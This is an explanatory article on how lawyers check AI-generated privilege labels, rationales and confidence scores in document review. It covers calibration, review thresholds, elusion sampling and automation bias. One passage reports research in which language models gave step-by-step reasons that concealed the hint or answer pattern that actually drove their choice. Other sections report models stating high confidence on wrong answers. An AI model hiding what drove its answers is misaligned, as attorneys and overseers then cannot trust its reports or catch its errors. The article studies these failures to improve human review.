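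Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but didn't change how much people said they trusted the model. Software that displays rationales could remove such phrases with little effort.

These were moral judgments, which are harder to verify than facts in a court file. The researchers also asked directly about errors, which a review screen normally doesn't do. Like the human participants, AI models had trouble with omissions. When they looked for the same planted errors, they were good at finding contradictions and inventions but much less reliable at finding what had been left out. Omissions were also the most common flaw in reasoning that six models produced without any tampering. A legal team that uses a second model to check the first may therefore still miss omissions.

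There is little evidence on newer reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine users chosen for their experience, and eight said they sometimes or often read the model's reasoning. The survey shows that some experienced users want to inspect the reasoning, but not that doing so helps them catch more mistakes.

### Reasons that did not drive the answer

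A rationale can be true without being the reason the model chose the label. Researchers call such a rationale *unfaithful*. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. They gave the models sample multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. On new questions, the models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step justifications almost never mentioned the pattern. Worledge and colleagues cite this work to explain why their assistant shows quotes from the file.

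Later models also often failed to mention what had influenced their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. For DeepSeek's R1, the figure was about 39%. These rates may not hold for newer models.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, whether people can verify an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model labels an email "privileged" because of a "Confidential" footer, but its stated rationale is that a lawyer is giving legal advice. If a lawyer is giving advice, the label is right and the rationale does no harm on that email.

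After reading fifty sound rationales, an attorney may conclude that the model can identify legal advice, and may then check its work less carefully. If a lunch invitation has the same footer as the earlier documents, the model may label it privileged too. A team that relies on the rationales to improve its instructions could also spend its time correcting the wrong thing. Reading more rationales won't reveal the footer's influence, but deleting the footer might. If the label changes, the footer influenced it, even though the rationale never mentioned the footer.

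### What accurate quotes leave out

Suppose that on March 3, Dana Ruiz asks Okafor whether the company must tell customers about the cracked valves. He replies, "My advice is to notify customers before we ship." This time the software has the staff directory and identifies him as the company's lawyer. It labels his reply "privileged", explains that in-house counsel is answering a manager's request for legal advice, and quotes his sentence accurately.

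On March 9, Ruiz forwards the reply to a buyer at an outside distributor, adding, "Here's what our lawyer says." Voluntarily sharing legal advice with an outsider generally waives the privilege. Assume Ruiz had the authority to share it and no exception applies. The reply is no longer privileged, so the label is wrong. The company will withhold an email that the other side is entitled to see.

Everything on the attorney's screen is nevertheless true. If she clicks on the quote, she will find Okafor's sentence at the cited location. Checking the quote could have exposed the mistake if the quote had been false or if Okafor had been an engineer. But the quote gives her no reason to look for an email sent six days later.

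A privilege label depends partly on whether anyone shared the lawyer's advice with an outsider. A single passage can show that a lawyer gave the advice, but someone has to search the later emails to confirm that nobody shared it. Similarly, in legal research, Koenecke and colleagues point out that an earlier case may closely match a lawyer's question and still be useless because a later decision overruled it. A reviewer can't tell this from an accurate quote of the earlier case.

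An explanation can mislead by omitting relevant text, even within one document. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that labels a film review "positive" and highlights its praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible.

Suppose 100 "privileged" suggestions include ten mistakes, four with false or misread quotes and six with accurate quotes but missing evidence. An attorney who checks every quote perfectly, and does nothing else, will catch four of the ten mistakes (40%), and six of the 96 suggestions she accepts will still be wrong. If the software improves and removes the four bad quotes before she sees them, the same checking will catch no mistakes, and d in the inequality above falls to zero. Better citations can therefore leave attorneys checking the part of a suggestion least likely to be wrong.

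### What the screen could add

The most direct remedy is to show evidence against the suggestion. Relativity's aiR does this with written "considerations." Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People became less likely to agree with those doubtful suggestions, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to work out the right answer after doubting the AI's suggestion.

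Specific facts should be more useful to reviewers than general doubts. A reviewer can check "Ruiz forwarded this text outside the company on March 9" in seconds and see which label is right. If the model never received the later email, it can't supply that fact, even when asked to argue against itself. An ordinary search for other messages containing Okafor's sentence, with any outside recipients marked, would be more dependable.

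The screen could also list the searches behind the suggestion and what each one covered. The attorney could then see, for example, that the software looked for forwarded copies in Okafor's mailbox but not in Ruiz's, which "No waiver found" alone would not show.

A list of the pages the model didn't read would serve the same purpose in a long file. The Los Angeles assistant, for example, passes only a few pages to the model at each step. An attorney doesn't have time to read all the rest, but if the screen shows that the software skipped the account statements on pages 38 to 44, she can at least open those.

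Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman suggest keeping the full document in view and highlighting the important parts, because a summary can omit a critical detail. They also propose showing several model answers side by side and marking where their citations differ. If one answer cites the March 9 email and the others don't, the difference would alert the attorney. But if that email was missing from the input for every answer, they would all agree on the wrong label.

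None of the experiments above tested a list of the searches a model ran or the pages it didn't read, and such lists could make review worse. They take time to read, and a long list of searches might make a suggestion look thorough, much as explanations made wrong answers more convincing. A legal team could test the lists by planting suggestions that quote the file accurately but omit contrary evidence elsewhere in it, then showing the lists to a randomly chosen half of its attorneys. If the lists work, those attorneys should catch more of the planted omissions than the other half without overturning more correct suggestions.

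## Can the uncertainty signal be trusted, and does it help?

An uncertainty signal is a number, grade or phrase that indicates how likely a suggestion is to be wrong. An attorney can use it to decide which suggestions to check closely, and the software can use it to decide which items to send her. It helps only if it tends to show more uncertainty for wrong suggestions than for right ones. This depends largely on how the software produces the signal.

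### How software produces a score

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the label is a single word, the software can use that word's probability as the score, as the Santa Clara team did with "yes" and "no". Longer answers need an average. *MARS* (2025), which describes a system of models that review one another's answers, uses

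confidence = exp[(log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log P_N) / N]

where P₁ to P_N are the probabilities of the answer's N tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of about 71%. This partly measures how predictable the wording is, so a right answer can score low because the model could have phrased it in several ways. Many providers of commercial models also don't give customers these probabilities.

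The simplest alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the numbers tend to be high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions and please human raters pushes its stated confidence higher still. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *HIRA* (Tian, Chen and Queiroz, 2026) describes a document classifier for banks that accepted a label if the model's confidence was at least 0.95. Small models that could see this threshold settled on exactly 0.95. Asking for one of five grades instead of a number produced a more useful spread.

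Software can also run the same question through the model several times and count the answers. If eight of ten runs produce "privileged", the score is 80%. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and the method works only if the answers can vary. Ahmadia and colleagues describe review tools that always choose the model's most likely response, so their answers rarely change between runs. Repetition also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, such as the one it makes on Dana Ruiz's email when it doesn't have the staff directory.

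A score can instead come from people's past decisions on similar items. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) describes such a score, built at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. The model reads a cancer patient's history and decides whether each change of drugs starts a new line of treatment. The software groups similar changes and estimates the chance of error from clinicians' earlier decisions.

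In a privilege review, the same method might work as follows. Attorneys have reviewed 18 emails with invoices from outside counsel and marked 15 privileged. The software adds one imaginary email of each kind, so that a small group can't produce a certainty, and estimates that (15 + 1)/(18 + 2), or 80%, of such emails are privileged. The model now labels another one "not privileged". It gave that label to four of the earlier 18, and attorneys overturned three of the four. Oni and colleagues give the group estimate the weight of four observations, so

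chance of error = (3 + 4 × 0.8) / (4 + 4) = 0.775

The suggestion therefore gets a score of 22.5%, regardless of the model's confidence. As attorneys review more emails of this type, their record counts for more and the group estimate for less. The weakness is that reviewers' mistakes distort the score. If attorneys routinely accept a wrong label, the software will give that label higher scores.

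When a file requires several decisions, the chance that all of them are right is lower than the score for any one. Oni and colleagues multiply the scores, which assumes the errors are independent. Seven requirements in a debt case, each scored at 95%, would give the whole case a score of only 70%.

### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the suggestions scored 90% are right. To test this, a team takes suggestions whose correct labels it knows, groups them by score, and compares each group's score with the share that were right. Here is an invented example with 1,000 suggestions:

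| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 points |

The average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.5 percentage points. Researchers call this average the *expected calibration error* and usually write it as 0.065.

A small gap doesn't guarantee a useful score. The model in the table is right on 805 of the 1,000 suggestions. If it gave every suggestion a score of 80.5%, the gap would be zero, but the scores wouldn't help an attorney tell which 195 were wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about constant scores. But badly calibrated scores can still be informative. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), an experiment on how people interpret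 confidence, one version of the AI was right more often when its confidence was low. An ideal observer who knew this pattern could have judged correctly 97% of the time whether the AI was right.

The *Brier score* measures both qualities. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then averages the squared difference between that result and the stated confidence, so lower is better. A wrong suggestion adds 0.90 to the total if its confidence was 95%, but only 0.36 if its confidence was 60%. The model in the table scores 0.147, and the one that always gives 80.5% scores 0.157. The model in the table does better despite its overconfidence because its confidence scores separate the safer suggestions from the riskier ones.

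### How well calibrated are the models?

The best models do about as well as a careful person on general questions, but many do much worse. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including spatial puzzles, calculations and some questions that only someone who had been there could answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103, and a human volunteer scored 0.105. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test.

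Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation. This is a concern for document review, where the number of documents makes small, cheap models attractive. However, none of the questions were legal, and newer models have since replaced the best ones tested.

The evidence from law is less encouraging. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer AI services 60 questions on Indian contract law in early 2026 and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10:

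| Service | Right answers | Average confidence | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 | 9.4 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 | 8.8 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 | 9.1 | 19 of 19 |

A lawyer who reviewed only the answers with a confidence score below 9 out of 10 would have seen none of Meta AI's mistakes. One question concerned a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that the court later recalled. Meta AI treated the point as settled and gave its answer a confidence score of 10. The instructions may have inflated the scores, because they told the services to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, so John and colleagues don't present their results as a formal measure of calibration.

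*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) tested newer models on 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models read the facts of each case and estimated the probability that the court had found a violation. The expected calibration error was 16 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21 for GPT-5.5. The estimates still ranked the cases fairly well. A case with a violation got a higher probability than one without about 83% of the time for Claude and 85% for GPT, although a simple model based on word frequencies did about as well. Predicting a court's decision is a different task from labelling a document.

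Saka, who works for a legal AI company, also tried using formulas for weighing evidence to combine the models' scores for individual paragraphs, but the calibration error rose to about 46 points. One formula used the training data's 90% violation rate, but only half of the test cases involved a violation. A legal team could make the same mistake by calibrating a score on the legal department's mailbox, where many emails are privileged, and then using it on the sales department's.

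Models are also overconfident when the right answer is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested six language models, mostly low-cost ones running with little or no reasoning, on 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the models had to choose which of five holdings, or legal rulings, the citation referred to, or answer "none of these". In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. The models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of these passages.

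Demir also tested four *decision models*, a new type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, wrongly picked a holding 30% of the time. But it also answered "none" on 26% of the passages where the correct holding was available, whereas every ordinary language model did so on fewer than 8%. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations, but sent more items to a person.

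Missing information is a particular problem in privilege review. Demir cites research in which Jev's confidence stayed high even when its input contained nothing relevant to the question. A high score on Ruiz's email would therefore not show that the model had accounted for Okafor's job. Separately checking that the sender and recipients appear in the staff directory would provide better evidence.

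### What reviewers do with the score

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much people use confidence scores. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants relied on the AI more appropriately after seeing its confidence levels. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people answered questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Bansal and colleagues' experiments can't isolate the effect of confidence scores, because every participant who had AI help also saw them.

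Certainty scores can affect how confident people feel about their own decisions. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Those who received no explanation averaged 5.88 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. The difference is small, but similar differences appeared in the groups that received explanations. An attorney who feels more confident because of a high score has less reason to open the document.

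That can reduce the number of errors she catches, even if she uses the score sensibly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and an attorney who sees no scores catches 60 of them. With scores on the screen, she checks the low-scoring suggestions more carefully and catches 80% of the errors there, but catches only 30% of those with high scores. The result depends on where the errors are:

| Errors with low scores | Errors with high scores | Errors caught |
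|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 64 + 6 = 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 32 + 18 = 50 |

The scores help her catch ten more errors in the first row and cause her to miss ten more in the second. She behaves the same way in both cases and can't tell from the screen which one she is in.

Attorneys may not learn from experience how far to trust a model's confidence scores. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an AI adviser. Participants learned how far to trust it only if they found out the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. These experiments tested advice rather than scores, but attorneys who never find out which labels were wrong have the same difficulty. A team could publish the actual accuracy for each range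 of scores, so that reviewers know, for example, that labels scored 95% have been correct 90% of the time on their own documents.

The format of the signal can also matter, as it did when Portela and colleagues compared percentages with relative scores. Confident wording in verbal signals can hide mistakes, as Park and colleagues found. Grades such as "borderline" avoid suggesting more precision than the model has. These grades sorted documents well in Redgrave's test of 1,600, but the test did not measure whether attorneys read the borderline documents more carefully.

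The software can also show every label it can't rule out. An attorney might see "privileged" alone for one email and "privileged or not privileged" for another. *Conformal prediction*, the method Saka used, relies on cases with known answers to set the cutoff for displaying a label, so that the displayed set contains the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the earlier ones. Saka cites one study in which people were more accurate with such sets than with sets of a fixed size, and a warning from another study that giving reviewers these sets doesn't guarantee better decisions.

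### When to send an item to an attorney

Software can also use the score to decide which items an attorney reviews. The best threshold depends on the cost L of a wrong label, the cost r of a review and the fraction c of mistakes the attorney would catch. Let p be the probability that the suggestion is right.

Without a review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. With one, the attorney misses a share 1 − c of the errors, so the expected cost is (1 − p)(1 − c)L + r. The review is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it prevents:

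(1 − p) × c × L > r

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p < 1 − r/(cL)

If an error costs $2,000, a review costs $5 and the catch rate is 0.6, the threshold is 1 − 5/(0.6 × 2,000), or about 0.996. The software should then send the attorney every suggestion with more than a 1 in 240 chance of being wrong. Even a suggestion with a 99% chance of being right is worth reviewing, because a $5 review prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $12.

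The threshold should differ between labels if their errors have different costs. If wrongly clearing a privileged email costs $20,000, the software should send every "not privileged" suggestion with confidence below about 0.9996 for attorney review. If wrongly withholding an ordinary email costs $200, the threshold for "privileged" suggestions is about 0.958. A single threshold for both labels would send either too many "privileged" suggestions for review or too few "not privileged" ones.

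The same formula can be used to work out the error cost implied by an existing threshold. With a $5 review and a catch rate of 0.6, a threshold of 0.95 makes sense only if an error costs about $167. A team that puts the cost of a mistaken disclosure far higher needs a higher threshold, even if 0.95 is the software's default.

The rule also has to allow for attorneys who overturn correct labels. If f is the false override rate and K is the cost of each false override, the condition becomes

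(1 − p)cL > r + pfK

If the false override rate is 2% and each false override costs $100, the threshold in the original example falls only from 0.996 to 0.994. If the rate is 4% and each one costs $2,000, the threshold falls to about 0.934, because the attorney's mistakes now cost much more than her time.

The threshold also falls when attorneys catch fewer errors. If they catch only 10%, the threshold in the original example is 0.975. Better checking would make many of the skipped reviews worthwhile, so it would be a mistake to use the lower threshold as a reason to review less.

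All these calculations treat the score as the true probability. If the model gives every suggestion 99.8% but is right only 95% of the time, the software will send nothing to the attorney, although each review would prevent an expected loss of $60. Stated confidence on a scale of 0 to 10 is also too coarse for a threshold of 0.996. If the team can do only a fixed number of reviews, it can start with the suggestions that have the highest expected loss. When the error costs and catch rates are the same for every item, this requires only that the scores rank suggestions correctly. But the team still needs calibrated scores to decide whether it is safe to stop reviewing.

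### Routing in practice

Oni and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to review in a simulation with 136 patients whose histories clinicians had already classified. They measured how many patients clinicians would have to review before no more than 5% of the whole group had an uncorrected error:

| How the software chose patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of which were wrong | 29.8% |
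| Score based on clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| Model's stated confidence | 62.2% |
| Random order | 81.9% |

The model, GPT-5-mini, gave 96% of its decisions a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. The software multiplied these similar scores together, so the overall confidence score for each patient mostly reflected the number of treatments. Ordering patients by this score still did better than random order, perhaps because longer histories have more chances for error. The calibration error was 28 percentage points for stated confidence and 6 for the score based on past decisions.

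The mistakes were concentrated in a few situations. Changes involving a transplant made up 8.7% of all changes but 34% of the errors, because the records often didn't give the reason for the transplant. If privilege errors also cluster, for example in forwarded emails, attorneys' past decisions could reveal the pattern even when the model is equally confident in all its classifications.

The simulation assumed that clinicians corrected every error in the histories they reviewed, but reviewers can miss errors in the cases routed to them. About three in ten patients initially had at least one error. If clinicians had caught only 60% of errors, reviewing every patient would still have left about 12% with an error, so no method of choosing which patients to review could have lowered that share to 5%.

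Tian and colleagues' system, HIRA, sent far fewer items to a person. It classifies trade-finance documents, such as invoices and certificates, into 80 categories. HIRA first compares a document with similar ones that already have labels. If those labels clearly favor one category, HIRA accepts it. Otherwise a language model examines the document, and if the model is still uncertain, a person decides. HIRA then uses each correction to classify later documents.

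The system sent 1,945 of 30,233 documents (6.4%) to a person, and one reviewer took about six working days to check them. The share fell from around 19% at the start to 6.2% at the end as the system accumulated corrections. On separate test documents, the final system's automatic labels were right 92.7% of the time. Even if it had sent only mislabeled documents to a person, about 1% of all documents would still have had a wrong label and no review. The true figure is probably higher, because some of the documents sent to a person would already have had the right label.

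Sending more documents to a person improved the results in a second test, on a public collection. When Tian and colleagues raised the language model's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, the share of documents a person corrected rose from 13% to 25%. The system's average F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, rose from 0.907 to 0.942.

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes a software audit of 56,198 pages from German public health insurers' websites. The software produced 35,998 records of passages that might need medical, legal or editorial attention, none of them a confirmed error, and queued 21,452 (59.6%) for further review. This share isn't comparable with HIRA's 6.4% because it covers only passages the software had already singled out, while HIRA's covers all documents.

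Saka's system for human rights cases was also cautious. In a test on 1,000 cases, it was right on 96.8% of those it decided without a lawyer, and it sent the lawyer 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong. Only 0.5% of all cases were both wrong and unreviewed. These figures imply that the system decided only about one case in six by itself. The lawyer may still miss errors in the cases she receives. If she caught 60% of them, she would correct about 58% of all the system's errors.

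### Sampling the items nobody reviewed

Reviewing only the items sent to attorneys can't show how many mistakes are among the rest. Möller had another AI model examine 300 low-priority pages, a sample that deliberately included more of the riskier kinds. The model found a possible reason for review on 100 pages, including 32 of the 75 with benefit or legal content but only one of the 30 with generally weak signals. Because the sample favoured risky pages and no person checked the results, they don't give an error rate for all 37,983 low-priority pages. They do show that it wasn't safe to assume a low-priority page had nothing wrong with it.

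E-discovery teams use an *elusion test* to check the documents that a review process set aside. Qualified reviewers read a random sample of these documents to estimate *elusion*, the share of them that are responsive. Elusion can be very low even when the process has missed a large share of the responsive documents, because the set-aside group is usually so large.

Ahmadia and colleagues give the example of a set of 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of which are responsive, based on an earlier sample. The process marks 8,500 documents responsive and discards 491,500. Reviewers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find ten that are responsive, so elusion is 10/1,500, or 0.67%. At that rate, the whole discarded set contains about 3,300 of the roughly 10,000 responsive documents, so recall is only about 67%.

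The estimate is also imprecise, despite the considerable work of reading 1,500 documents, because only ten were responsive. The 95% confidence interval for elusion runs from about 0.35% to 1.2%, which puts recall between 41% and 83%.

Even if a random sample of the discarded documents contains no responsive ones, the process may have missed many. Under the *rule of three*, a statistical shortcut, if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 documents therefore puts elusion below about 1%. In this example, 1% of the discarded set is 4,915 documents, almost half of all the responsive ones. To be confident that the process missed no more than about 500, the team would need a clean sample of roughly 3,000.

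Attorneys can use the same test to check a routing threshold. In the example with the $2,000 error, leaving a group of suggestions unreviewed makes sense only if fewer than one in 240, or 0.42%, are wrong. Suppose the software leaves 100,000 emails unreviewed, and attorneys find three wrong labels in a random sample of 1,500. The estimated error rate is 0.2%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.58%, so the true rate could still be above 0.42%. If they find no errors, the upper limit is about 0.2%, and the team has good evidence that reviewing the whole group would cost more than it saved.

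The sample should include the highest-scoring suggestions, because a team that checks only suggestions near the threshold will miss confident mistakes. The team can sample risky groups more heavily, such as emails whose senders or recipients aren't in the staff directory, as long as it weights the results by each group's true size. Reviewers should label the sample without seeing the model's answers. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend considering a new validation whenever the model, instructions or documents change substantially, since an earlier sample may no longer represent the items the software leaves unreviewed.

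## Do the order of steps, the effort required and the workload change how reviewers check?

Two legal teams using the same screen can check suggestions very differently if one has its attorneys record their own answer before the suggestion appears and the other lets them approve fifty suggestions with one click. Researchers have tested the order of steps on professionals and the public, but not on attorneys. Most of the evidence on workload comes from medicine and laboratory search tasks, and the best-documented case of unequal effort is a British government tool.

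### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

An attorney who sees "not privileged" before she reads Dana Ruiz's email has to find a reason to doubt the label. If she reads the email first and records "privileged", she has to settle the disagreement when the model suggests otherwise. Psychologists call a step that interrupts quick acceptance a *cognitive forcing function*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose.

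Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs in an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

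| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those meals without any AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. The averages imply that accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people decide first over making them wait briefly.

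Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Average liking was 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance, although people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. People who liked or trusted the system less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, but they may have liked it less because they had noticed its mistakes.

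*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is the best test of the order of steps on professionals. In it, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image, and eight had to record their own answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who decided first.

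Deciding first seemed to help when the AI was wrong and to hurt when it was right. On the findings with the most reliable gold labels, accuracy was 66% instead of 62% when the AI was wrong, and 94% instead of 96% when it was right. There were so few radiologists that both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first raises total accuracy only when more than a third of the AI's suggestions are wrong. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, deciding first is worthwhile only if missing an error does at least 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct suggestion.

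The radiologists who decided first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI disagreed. They also rated the AI as less useful, even though it was more accurate than they were. An attorney who overlooks Tom Okafor's job might likewise keep her wrong answer after the software correctly identifies him as a lawyer. A team could reduce this risk by sending unresolved disagreements to a colleague.

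Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answers took no longer, averaging 189 seconds per image compared with 191 for those who saw the answers immediately. The order also made little difference for findings that needed urgent care, where the two groups agreed with the AI's flags 65% and 67% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists may put more effort into those findings whatever the order. Attorneys might do the same with an email to the general counsel, and deciding first would then matter more for routine documents.

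Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs failed most clearly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing designs can make automation bias worse. Deciding first is reasonable to try in a privilege review, but a legal team would need to measure both the catch rate and the false override rate to know whether it works.

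### One click to accept, a written reason to reject

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on next and what action to consider. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes the tool using documents that the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that this design, combined with targets and backlogs, encourages officials to rubber-stamp the tool's recommendations.

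The Home Office told the information regulator that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones (ICO, *Decision notice*, 2024). Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action until someone enters it in a separate casework system, so acceptance involves some work too. The regulator accepted this account, but it was deciding which documents the Home Office had to release, not how carefully its staff checked. Neither source gives the share of recommendations that officials reject, so this example illustrates the design but doesn't show its effect.

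Requiring a written reason for each override takes little time in a privilege review. If an attorney overrides 16 of 500 suggestions in a day and each reason takes 20 seconds, she spends about five minutes writing reasons. But the extra work always comes when she doubts the model. If she is unsure about an email and behind schedule, accepting the label is the quickest way to move on.

The rule also has advantages. The reasons help the team correct its instructions to the model, and having to write one may prevent careless overrides. The law students in Los Angeles overturned at least 39 correct suggestions, and asking for a reason might have stopped some of them. Suppose the rule deters ten wrong overrides and three right ones. Overall, seven more labels are correct, but if the three right overrides would have kept privileged emails from reaching the other side, the client is probably worse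 off.

Asking for a reason for acceptances as well as rejections removes the imbalance, but at 20 seconds each, reasons for all 500 daily decisions take 2.8 hours. Attorneys may also start typing "agree" or copying the model's rationale without checking. A faster version asks for a reason for every rejection and a random 10% of acceptances, and only after the attorney has clicked. With 16 rejections and 48 acceptances, this takes about 21 minutes a day.

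The form of the question probably matters too. An attorney can answer "Why do you agree?" with a stock phrase, but has to look at the names to answer "Which person in this email is a lawyer?" For Ruiz's email, that question could lead her to check the staff directory.

### Time pressure and batch approval

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images in each round.

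The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm that time pressure had done when they worked alone. However, in about 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct judgment because of wrong AI advice. Under the time limit, these errors were no more frequent but were larger, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Everyone worked with the AI in the second round, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

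Researchers often measure this kind of influence by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight on the AI's advice is 10/20, or 0.5. An attorney can't move halfway from "privileged" to "not privileged", so giving the AI slightly more weight will leave most of her labels unchanged and switch the doubtful ones. The result should apply more directly to graded labels, such as a relevance score from 0 to 4.

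Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied on automation more when they were short of time, and others in which they relied on it less. The pathology results therefore don't establish how well attorneys would check at the Los Angeles court's pace of four minutes a case, but they suggest that a team should look at the seriousness of accepted errors as well as their number.

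Batch approval reduces the time per document much further, because the attorney opens only a few documents before approving a whole list of suggested labels. It also creates the largest gap of any design between the effort of accepting a label and the effort of rejecting one, since one click accepts fifty labels while each rejection requires finding and opening a particular document. If she opens five documents at random from a batch of fifty that contains one wrong label, she has a 10% chance of opening the mislabeled document. Even if four documents are mislabeled, the chance that she opens at least one of them is only about 35%.

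Batch approval makes sense when one decision settles every document in the batch, as with fifty identical copies of a newsletter. It is riskier for emails that only look similar. Fifty messages may contain the same legal advice, but if one went to an outside distributor, the company may have waived privilege.

### When errors are rare

As models improve, attorneys see fewer wrong suggestions, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss at least 40% of the targets in a visual search when targets appear in 10% or fewer of the images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people became four times as likely to miss a target when the share of bags containing one was reduced from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and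 airport security officers show the same effect.

Habit may be part of the explanation. After many images with no target, people answer "nothing there" more quickly, sometimes before they have finished looking. Their attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 members of the public in which targets appeared 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

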